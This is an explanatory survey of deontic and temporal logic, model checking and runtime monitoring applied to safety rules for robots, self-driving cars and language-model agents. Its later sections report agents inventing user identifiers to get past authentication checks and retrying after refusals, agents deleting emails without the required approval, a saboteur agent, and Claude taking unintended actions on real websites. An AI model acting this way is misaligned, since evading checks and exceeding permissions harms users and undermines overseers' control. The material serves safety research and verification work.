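Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, define duties without using values. At each stage of a history, their models label at least one of an agent's possible actions as allowed, and the agent ought to see to it that p if every allowed action guarantees p. Operators for "next" and "until" express duties that persist, such as paying interest every year until one has repaid a loan. The hospital could require kidney tests from the stage after the first dose until the drug has left the body. An agent's duties at one stage are the same whatever anyone does at that stage, so an action can change only later duties.

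Rong and Ding prove that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas and that a computer can decide whether a formula is valid. This makes it possible to check a set of rules for consistency before installing it. But someone has to supply the labels, including when every action is hazardous. At least one action must always be allowed, but this requirement doesn't make that action safe.

### What an agent can be obliged to achieve

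In Horty's logic, the treatment agent has no duty to avoid both hazards, because no choice guarantees avoiding both. If it gives gentamicin and the patient's kidneys fail, it has broken no duty. This follows from the principle that "ought" implies "can". *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026; originally written for a 2020 conference) distinguishes ten versions of the principle. Four of them give different results for two possible duties of the treatment agent.

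| Version | The agent ought to bring about p only if | Avoid both hazards | Keep the kidneys undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual possibility | p is true on some history | possible duty | possible duty |
| Ability | some choice guarantees p | no duty | possible duty |
| Opportunity | p is true on some history and false on another | possible duty | possible duty |
| Control | one choice guarantees p and another guarantees ¬p | no duty | no duty |

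Control is too strict a requirement for safety work. The agent can protect the kidneys by giving the other antibiotic, but it cannot be sure of damaging them, since gentamicin might do no harm. It would be absurd to excuse an agent from preventing a harm because it could not reliably cause it.

Ability, the version of "ought implies can" that Horty's logic implies, is more reasonable, but when every option is hazardous, it removes the duty to avoid both hazards just when the patient is in most danger. A weaker, normative version keeps the duty and adds that the agent ought to be *able* to fulfil it. This points to an earlier failure, such as the hospital not stocking a third drug. van Berkel and Lyon show that accepting ability means also accepting actual possibility and the consistency of duties, whereas the normative version is independent of all three. Their models can represent the normative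 version because the ideal worlds need not be among the histories still open to the agent.

### Rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology division. Mobileye's researchers argued that the rules would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. They described safe distances with equations of motion but did not express the rules in a logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assumed that all the cars share one scale of values, which suits rules meant for everyone on the road.

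| RSS rule | Final formalisation |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not hit someone from behind | Refrain from deliberately seeing to it that one hits someone from behind |
| 2. Do not cut in recklessly | See to it that no cut-in is ever reckless |
| 3. Right of way is given, not taken | Never proceed without being granted right of way; as a group, grant it to someone |
| 4. Be careful where visibility is limited | none, too vague |
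| 5. Avoid an accident if this causes no other | none, too vague |
| 6. Do not wait forever for a perfect gap | If one wants to change lanes, refrain from deliberately waiting to be granted right of way |

The omission of rule 5 matters here, because it is the only one that concerns a choice between accidents.

Their first version of rule 1 required the car to see to it that it hits nobody from behind, which is impossible when a collision has become unavoidable, perhaps through no fault of the car. The final version solves this problem, since nobody can deliberately see to something inevitable, but it weakens the rule far too much. A car deliberately sees to a collision only if its choice leads to one on *every* history. A car that follows another at high speed with hardly any gap therefore complies with the rule if it avoids a crash on even one history. Dynamic deontic logic permitted Russian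 roulette for the same reason.

Rule 3 was harder. The first version forbade each car to proceed unless all the others had given it right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if an agent ought to see to it that A or B, and A has become impossible, then it ought to see to it that B. A car sliding on a wet road cannot help proceeding, so it would have a duty to make all the others give way. To avoid this, they made granting right of way a duty of the whole group, and each car's only duty was not to proceed without it. But the new individual rule still amounts to "do not proceed, or have right of way", so the same theorem applies and the sliding car again has a duty to ensure something that depends on others.

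Rules 3 and 6 also conflict. Mobileye included rule 6 because overcautious cars would block traffic. Under its formalisation, a car trying to change lanes must not make a choice that guarantees waiting, unless waiting is inevitable. Each optimal choice must therefore contain a history where the car moves before it has right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this, but argue that the car can still have both duties if that history stops being optimal at a later moment. But by the definition of ought, the car has the duty in rule 3 only if *every* history in every optimal choice obeys it, and this history does not. So as formalised, the two rules cannot both be duties of a car that is trying to change lanes and has an alternative to waiting. This conflict is probably the most useful finding from the formalisation.

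Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also criticise Mobileye's principle that a car is responsible only for accidents it is involved in. A car that brakes repeatedly might cause two others to collide behind it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise the principle as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from causing such an accident. In STIT logic, deliberately refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to deliberately doing it, so the principle allows cars to cause accidents between others. The objection is sound, but the proof covers only cases where the car's choice makes the accident certain, and repeated braking usually just makes one more likely.

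Finally, they give an algorithm that checks whether a model of a car has a given duty. It calculates the best and worst value that can follow each first action, discards any action whose best value is below another's worst, and tests whether all the remaining actions guarantee the required result. The value might be the shortest time to collision over a history. Because the algorithm compares whole ranges rather than individual states, it can miss dominance. Suppose two brands of the other antibiotic differ only in that the second causes nausea, so the first has a loss of 0 or 100 and the second a loss of 1 or 101. The first is better in every state, but the algorithm would keep both because their ranges overlap.

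### Dominance against expected utility

The main objection to Horty's ought is that dominance ignores probability. Suppose gentamicin damaged the kidneys of 99% of patients and only 1% of infections resisted the other antibiotic. The expected loss would be 59.4 for gentamicin and 1 for the other drug, but neither would dominate the other, so both would still be optimal in Horty's logic.

Unlikely states can also remove duties. Suppose one patient in a million has an allergy that makes either antibiotic fatal, with a loss of 10,000. In that state waiting is better than both drugs, so neither drug dominates it. Waiting becomes optimal, and the agent no longer has a duty to give an antibiotic to anyone it has not tested for the allergy, even though the expected loss from each drug rises by only about 0.01. Dominance therefore tends to permit every option when remote disasters like this one are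 possible, whereas absolute safety forbids them all.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, instead make an agent's duties depend on its beliefs, represented as probabilities. Under an expected-utility version of ought, the optimal choices are those with the highest expected value, and the agent ought to bring about whatever all of those choices guarantee. With the weights used earlier, the agent ought to give the other antibiotic because it has the lowest expected loss, and the rare allergy does not change this.

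Under this version, a small change in the resistance rate can reverse the ranking of the two drugs, so an agent with poor data may be unable to tell which duty it has. Because the duty depends on the agent's beliefs, errors in those beliefs can also lead to the wrong duty. An agent that wrongly believes gentamicin harms one patient in 100 calculates an expected loss of 0.6, against 5 for the other antibiotic, and so under this version it ought to give gentamicin. That may be a fair standard for deciding whether to blame the agent, but it does not protect the patient. Expected utility can also require an agent to accept a small chance of grave harm in return for enough minor benefits.

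The objection to dominance is still decisive for an agent that has even rough probabilities, and the agent can use them without treating them as exact. Suppose it knows only that gentamicin harms between 8% and 12% of patients, which gives an expected loss between 4.8 and 7.2. If between 2% and 4% of infections are resistant to the other antibiotic, that drug's expected loss is between 2 and 4, which is always lower, so the agent ought to give it. If the resistance rate is between 2% and 8%, the ranges of expected loss overlap, and the agent's only duty is to give one of the two. Dominance is the extreme case in which the agent knows nothing about the probabilities.

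### Learning to act within a duty

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine expected utility with a separate constraint. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards which action to take. Its environment is a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

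V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)], where 0 < γ < 1

Makarova and Abbas use the example of a home-care robot that earns rewards for quickly reminding someone to take medicine, helping with a shower and making breakfast. The quickest order may be unacceptable, because the medicine should be taken after breakfast. Writing such norms into the reward is error-prone, so Makarova and Abbas state the norms as a formula. A typical constraint is that, with probability at least λ, the agent avoids hazards until it reaches its goal. The agent then looks for the most valuable policy that satisfies the formula.

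Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. For each state s, calculate the value of the current policy and the probability x(s) of fulfilling the norm from there.
3. For each available action, calculate the probability of fulfilling the norm by taking that action once and then returning to the current policy. Keep the actions for which this is at least λ.
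4. Switch to the most valuable of these actions if it improves the policy. In a variant with exploration, choose one at random with probability ε.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

They tested it on two small environments and found the true optimum for each constraint by trying every policy.

| Environment | Constraint | Best possible value | Result without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach state 3, probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
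| Four states | reach state 2 before state 3, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six-state robot grid | reach state 2, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| Six-state robot grid | reach goal without entering hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a local optimum |

In the third test, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a third of the best policy's value, because no single change improved it. Exploration helped, but under the hazard constraint the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even at the most successful setting, ε = 0.4. These environments are small enough to try every policy, so the results do not show how the method would perform on a real robot.

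Deontic logic plays a limited part in this. In the version of STIT that Makarova and Abbas use, a duty is whatever holds when the agent maximises some value, but the designer supplies the constraint directly and nobody specifies the value behind it. They acknowledge that this risks being circular, since one might need the formula to decide which histories are best. Their main proof does not use the STIT part of the theory, and the algorithm would work the same way for a constraint unrelated to ethics.

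The proof also has a gap that matters for safety. Makarova and Abbas claim that every policy the algorithm produces satisfies the constraint, but step 3 tests each action only from the state where the agent takes it. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.5. From the starting state, its only action leads to a junction half the time and to a dead end otherwise. At the junction, a careful action always reaches the goal, while a more rewarding one reaches it half the time. The careful policy satisfies the constraint, with an overall success probability of 0.5. The algorithm still accepts the more rewarding action, because that action succeeds with probability 0.5 from the junction, and the robot's overall chance of success falls to 0.25. Recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would prevent this.

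## Checking all courses of events, from computer programs to language-model agents

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm could accept a policy that broke the constraint over the robot's whole journey. Temporal logic can state requirements about entire courses of events, and model checking lets a computer check whether all of them meet such a requirement. The philosopher Arthur Prior created temporal logic, originally called tense logic, in the 1950s and 1960s. Computer scientists adapted it to programs in the 1970s and developed model checking in the early 1980s. Researchers now apply both to language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email or running a command.

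### Always and eventually, on all paths or some

Four operators describe a single path, starting from its first world:

- **X p** (next): p is true at the second world.
- **G p** (always): p is true at every world on the path.
- **F p** (eventually): p is true at one or more worlds on the path.
- **p U q** (until): q is true at some world, and p is true at every world before it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* distinguishes linear models of time from tree-like models, where the past is fixed but the future may branch. In a tree, a claim about the future has to specify which branches it covers, so computation tree logic (CTL) puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") before each path operator.

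The delivery robot illustrates the combinations. It can go from *kerb* to *door* either directly or through *road*, where it blocks traffic (h). Once it is at *door* (d), it stays there.

| Formula | Meaning | At *kerb* |
|---|---|---|
| AG ¬h | On all paths, never h | false, because one path goes through *road* |
| EF h | On some path, eventually h | true, for the same reason |
| AF d | On all paths, eventually d | true, because both paths end at *door* |
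| EG ¬h | On some path, never h | true, because the robot can go straight to *door* |

AG ¬h is true when the hazard h occurs on no path, and EF h is true when it occurs on at least one, so the two always have opposite truth values. If s stands for any possible step, AG ¬h is equivalent to [s*]¬h in dynamic logic. AG ¬h is false at *kerb*, although the two-step formula [s;s]¬h was true there, because AG ¬h also covers the worlds passed through before the second step is complete.

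Linear temporal logic (LTL) leaves out A and E and requires a formula to hold on every path. It is simpler but cannot express some claims about choice. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, compares two vending machines. After taking a coin, the first can deliver either soda or beer, while the second blocks one of its two buttons at random. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no LTL formula about payments and drinks can distinguish them. A CTL formula can, by requiring that one step after payment either drink may still come next. Recovery from a hazard involves the same kind of claim. If r means that the agent is in a safe resting state, AG EF r requires that the agent can still reach one whatever has happened so far.

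### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, namely those that satisfy it. They define two kinds:

- P is a **safety property** if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P.

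"The patient never has kidney damage" is a safety property, because once the damage has occurred nothing later can make the statement true. "The infection eventually clears" is a liveness property, because an infection that has lasted a month may still clear. A monitor can therefore detect a breach of a safety property when it happens, but no finite record can prove that a liveness property has failed. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property here into a safety property, because "The infection clears within ten days" is permanently false if the infection is still present after ten days.

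Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every sequence that is in P or outside S. A sequence is in both S and L exactly when it is in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, then S contains no continuation either, because removing any such continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. Every continuation is then outside S and so in L.

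The requirement "the kidneys stay undamaged until the infection clears" combines a safety property, that no damage occurs before the infection clears, with a liveness property, that the infection eventually clears. An agent that waits forever may satisfy the first but not the second, so a designer who checks only safety properties can approve an agent that does nothing.

### Searching backwards from the hazard

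To test "on all paths, never h" in a finite model, a program can start from the hazard and work backwards:

1. Put every world where h is true into a set Z.
2. Add every world that has an arrow into Z, and record that arrow.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new world joins.
4. AG ¬h is true at the worlds outside Z and false at those inside. From any world in Z, the recorded arrows lead to the hazard.

After n rounds, Z contains exactly the worlds from which h is at most n steps away. The program has to examine each arrow only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the model, even though the model may contain infinitely many paths. When the test fails, the recorded path shows the designer how the hazard can arise.

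In the treatment example, suppose the agent can still give gentamicin after the other antibiotic has failed (w4) or after waiting (w5). Gentamicin leads to w1 or w2 from there too, and if the agent does nothing, the patient stays in the same world. The worlds w1, w2 and w3 lead only to themselves. The search for kidney damage runs as follows.

| Round | Worlds that join Z | Reason |
|---|---|---|
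| Start | w2 | the patient has kidney damage |
| 1 | w0, w4, w5 | gentamicin can lead from each of them to w2 |
| 2 | none | every world with an arrow into Z is already in Z |

The present world, w0, is in Z, so AG ¬h1 is false there, and the program returns the path w0, w2.

If the hospital responds by forbidding gentamicin as the first treatment, w4 and w5 join in the first round and w0 in the second. The program then returns a longer path, such as w0, w4, w2, on which the other antibiotic fails and the agent then gives gentamicin. Forbidding gentamicin altogether makes AG ¬h1 true at w0, but a patient whose infection resists the other antibiotic then stays at w4 forever, so "the infection eventually clears" fails on that path.

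### Paths and strategies

AG ¬h is a demanding test because it covers every path, including those on which the agent chooses badly. A designer may instead want to know whether the agent *can* avoid the hazard by choosing well, however its actions turn out. As in STIT logic, the agent's choice narrows the possible histories but does not determine which one occurs.

The backward search needs one change to answer this. Step 2 now adds a world to Z only if *every* action available there can lead into Z. When the search ends, each world outside Z has at least one action that cannot lead into Z. Always choosing such an action is a strategy that avoids h.

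For kidney damage, Z starts with w2 and never grows, because the agent can give the other antibiotic at w0 and can wait at w4. When either hazard counts, Z starts with w2, w4 and w5. Then w0 joins, because gentamicin can lead to w2, the other antibiotic can lead to w4, and waiting leads to w5.

| Claim at w0 | Kidney damage | Either hazard |
|---|---|---|
| On all paths, the hazard never occurs | false | false |
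| The agent has a strategy that avoids it | true | false |
| On some path, the hazard never occurs | true | true |

Each claim implies the one below it, but not the reverse, as the table shows. The path that avoids both hazards depends on luck as well as the choice of drug. There is a strategy that avoids kidney damage, but it works by leaving a resistant infection untreated.

A strategy can also depend only on what the agent observes. The four worlds used earlier differ in whether the kidneys tolerate gentamicin and whether the infection resists the other antibiotic. In three of them, at least one of the two drugs avoids both hazards. But the agent cannot tell the worlds apart, and no single drug works in all three.

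Even when a strategy exists, the agent may not follow it. A designer can enforce it by blocking every action that might lead into Z. Outside Z, this always leaves the agent at least one action.

### What the worlds are for a language-model agent

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for language-model agents. In the models it describes, a state records the progress of the task, the agent's memory and the tools it has called. A transition is an action, such as a tool call. Basic statements record facts relevant to safety, such as "authenticated", "personal data exposed" or "budget exceeded". A typical requirement is G(¬authenticated → ¬access), which forbids the agent from accessing data unless it is authenticated. Because plans are finite, Dantas and colleagues use a version of LTL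 for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means "before the plan ends".

Nobody can read the arrows of such a model directly from a language model's parameters. Researchers obtain them in several other ways:

- **From the plan.** A language model translates the agent's written plan into a Kripke model. GPT-5 scored 96.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall when classifying whether plans met their specifications, but nobody verified that the Kripke models had the right meaning.
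- **From the workflow.** A program called AgentProof extracts a graph from the software that connects an agent's steps. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.
- **From the designer.** AgentVerify uses a finite-state machine that someone defines in advance. The language model appears in it as a component whose choices are unpredictable.
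- **From past behaviour.** ProbGuard estimates from records of earlier runs how likely each state is to follow another.

The designer's model can give the firmest guarantee. If AG ¬h is true when the language model may choose any action open to it, then no choice it makes can lead to the hazard, provided that the surrounding software works as described. But the search may report many paths that the language model would never take.

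Requirements must also be translated into formal language, and these translations are often wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. It followed the grammar in 96.1% of cases but captured the meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In a separate test on temporal logic, accuracy was 44.4%, or 86.1% when the system could resolve ambiguities with the user. Newer models may do better, but small errors in a formula can reverse its effect. For example, if the rule "get approval before deleting a file" is translated as G(delete → F approved), an agent can satisfy the formula by deleting the file first and getting approval afterwards.

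### What learned probabilities guarantee

ProbGuard's model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition. Probabilistic temporal logic replaces A and E with a threshold, so that P≥0.99[G ¬h] means that the hazard never occurs with probability at least 0.99. To test this, a program calculates the probability x(w) of ever reaching the hazard from each world w. It is 1 where h is true and 0 where no path leads to h. Everywhere else it is the average over the next worlds:

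x(w) = Σ P(w, v) × x(v), summed over the worlds v

Suppose the treatment agent always starts with the other antibiotic and gives gentamicin only if that fails. With the invented weights from earlier, the probability of kidney damage is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. P≥0.99[G ¬h1] is therefore true at w0, although AG ¬h1 is false.

Learning the probabilities weakens the guarantee further, because a missing arrow may only mean that nobody has observed the transition yet. An agent that violates a rule in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a violation. ProbGuard's statistical bounds account for this uncertainty, but they assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones, and a new tool or an updated language model can change the probabilities.

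In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, with no false alarms. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks.

### Monitoring one course of events

A monitor follows only the course of events that is unfolding, so it can work without a complete model of the alternatives. *Safety Supervisory Control, Model-Based Hazard Monitoring, and Temporal Logic* (Favaro, 2016) combines temporal formulas with a continuously updated hazard level and applies them to aircraft that abandon a takeoff. Recommended practice allows pilots to abandon a takeoff only below a set decision speed. The hazard level could explain why some aircraft that braked below that speed still had accidents and others that braked above it did not. Favaro also proposed a temporal constraint to overcome a hidden error in an aircraft's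 engine-control logic, an error that had turned a hazardous situation into a fatal crash.

For language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature method. The system Agent-C checks each tool call while the language model generates it and steers the model towards a call that obeys the temporal rules. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its score for useful task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

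Blocking actions without offering an alternative can work much worse. In one study of two open-weight models on customer-service tasks, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and kept trying after each refusal. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of these figures as very low because they come from a single study in one domain. The pattern is still plausible, since a block enforces a safety property but doesn't help the agent finish its task.

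### Recognising household hazards and removing them

Sometimes the hazard is already present when the agent arrives, so "never h" is false from the start. The agent then has to remove the hazard before continuing, which is roughly G(h → (c U ¬h)), where c means that the agent is taking corrective action. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 30 simulated kitchens. Under the policy it defines as correct, if any of six hazard conditions is true, the agent takes the corrective action for that hazard until the condition is false. Otherwise, the agent takes the next step of its task. The policy does not specify which hazard to deal with first if there are two.

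The hazards included fires, spoilage and objects at risk of damage, such as a phone in a sink. Eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families took two tests. In the first, each model judged whether a scene contained a hazard and described it. In the second, it acted as the robot and chose the next action during a household task. The table gives average results for trials in which the models received an accurate written description of the scene along with the image.

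| Model | Recognised the hazard | Chose the action to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell to 52.5% and 33.1% with images alone. Poor planning in general doesn't explain the gap between the two tests, because Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of steps without a hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models put the task first. When a second copy of Qwen 3 VL 32B watched for hazards and passed on warnings, the success rate rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. The rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for misused appliances but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for fires.

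The scoring probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had inserted none, so their readiness to report hazards may have raised their recognition scores. In the action test, a model succeeded only if it chose the prescribed action and labelled its purpose as removing a hazard. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the correct history of actions at every step, so earlier mistakes could not disrupt the robot's later actions as they might in a real kitchen. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on only 100 examples because of the cost. The results are still good reason not to treat a model's correct answer about a hazard as evidence that it will act on that hazard.

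### Constraints overlooked in long tasks

An agent may also follow a rule at first and overlook it later. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking.

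Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance and other tools. Each had four versions, with a short or long history and with or without a reminder of the rule when the task resumed. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, and contained no attack or attempt to mislead the agent. They tested each of seven models five times on every version. GPT-5.5's results were as follows.

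| History | Rule repeated? | Task completed safely | Task completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | no | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | yes | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | no | 76.3% | 12.4% |

Neither a long history nor the lack of a reminder was a problem on its own. The strictest measure is the share of paired runs in which the model completed a task safely after a long history with the reminder, but unsafely without the reminder. This happened in 11.5% of pairs for GPT-5.5 and in 6.8% to 27.8% for the other models. Random variation between runs can explain little of GPT-5.5's figure, since GPT-5.5 completed only 1% of tasks unsafely in each of the other three versions.

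Shen and colleagues also tested a defence that stores each rule, restores it when a related task begins, and audits every proposed action before it takes effect. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions and completed 94.0% of tasks safely, up from 76.3%.

### Small risks over many opportunities

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of violating a constraint at each of 100 independent opportunities. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Shen and colleagues prove a more general result that does not require independence. Assume that at every opportunity, whatever has happened so far without a violation, the chance of a violation is at least ε. Each opportunity then multiplies the chance of still being safe by at most 1 − ε, so after n opportunities:

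P(at least one violation) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

As n grows, this bound approaches 1. AF h may still be false, because the model contains a path, with probability zero, on which the agent complies every time.

The proof requires a minimum risk, ε, at each opportunity, which benchmarks such as this one do not establish because they measure average rates. If 1% of agents violate the constraint at every opportunity and the other 99% never do, the average rate at each opportunity is 1%, and the chance that a randomly chosen agent ever violates the constraint is also 1%, not 63%. The risk may also fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves at each opportunity, the chance of ever violating the constraint stays below 2%.

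The calculation is still a good reason to distrust a clean test record. GPT-5.5's perfect result with the defence came from 515 runs. An agent with a 0.5% violation rate has about an 8% chance of completing that many independent runs without a violation, and a 39% chance of at least one violation over 100 further opportunities. The five repetitions of each scenario were not fully independent, so the evidence for a very low rate is weaker still. The audit helps more than these figures suggest if it blocks every breach of a rule it has correctly stored, but it cannot enforce a rule that the first stage failed to extract or restore.

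### Networks that learn the accessibility relation

The models discussed so far get their arrows from people, plans, software or frequencies. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, let a neural network learn them. Each arrow from w to v has a strength A(w, v) between 0 and 1, and each statement has a degree of truth. The value of □φ at w is roughly the minimum, over all worlds v, of

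1 − A(w, v) + φ(v)

with a maximum of 1. The network uses a smooth version of the minimum, so that training can adjust every arrow. This version never gives □φ a higher value than the exact minimum would.

In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) gives the example of a car at a red light. Arrows to possible situations represent permission. The arrow to waiting has strength 1, the arrow to driving off after the light turns green 0.9, and the arrow to driving through on red 0.6. The condition red → ¬move is fully true in the first two situations and false in the third, so the rule □(red → ¬move) has the value 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Training treats the missing 0.6 as an error and reduces it by weakening the arrow to driving through on red.

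Training the arrows to make a rule true is sensible when they represent permission but dangerous when they represent what can happen. If "never drive through on red" is false because the brakes may fail, training could make it true by weakening the arrow to the world where the brakes fail, and the model would then omit a hazard that still exists on the road. The "permissible" worlds of 1994 were open to the same confusion between what is permitted and what can happen. A designer should therefore learn outcome arrows from observations and not let a safety rule alter them.

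Sulc and Naddour tested their networks on four applications, including story order and graph colouring. In the application most relevant to safety, six language-model agents, one of them a saboteur, negotiated a budget. The network learned how much to trust each agent from the consistency of its statements. When the saboteur contradicted itself blatantly, the network and a language model acting as judge both identified it in all 15 runs. When the saboteur shifted its position politely and an honest agent merely sounded suspicious, the network identified the saboteur in 12 runs and the judge did so in 3. But the network also received scores from a separate program that detects contradictions, so the comparison does not show how much the modal part contributed.

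Sulc's later examples include warehouse robots, a code-review system that decides when to consult another reviewer, and a team of drones that includes an attacker. Sulc presents these as illustrations and reports that simpler methods do as well on most of the tasks. The main advantage is that people can inspect each learned arrow and check whether the relation is, for example, reflexive or transitive.

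### Too many worlds and missing worlds

A model with n independent yes-or-no statements can have 2ⁿ worlds, so 40 statements allow about 1.1 trillion. Adding agents multiplies the number of states, so three agents with 1,000 states each have a billion joint states. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software task may need hundreds. A program can efficiently decide questions about strategy when all the agents see everything, but no program can decide them in general when agents with perfect memory have only partial information about each other.

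The backward search is fast because many courses of events lead to the same world, and it examines that world only once. This advantage disappears if a language-model agent's state includes its entire history, because no two histories then lead to the same state. With ten possible actions at each step, 30 steps produce 10³⁰ states. Designers therefore keep only a few facts, such as whether the agent is authenticated, and merge all states in which those facts are the same.

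Merging states can hide the cause of a failure. In Shen and colleagues' scenarios, the task, the rule and the user's authority were the same in all four versions. A model that recorded only those facts would merge the versions into one state, even though GPT-5.5 was about 12 times as likely to complete the task unsafely in one of them. Adding the distance since the last reminder would separate them, but someone first has to discover that this distance matters.

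Even a complete search covers only the worlds and arrows in the model. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. A model confined to the intended test environment would have left these actions out. A monitor can stop an agent that makes a transition missing from the model, but if the monitor detects the transition only afterwards, the action may already have done harm. To prevent that, the surrounding software has to block every action missing from the model, for example by cutting off internet access during a test.
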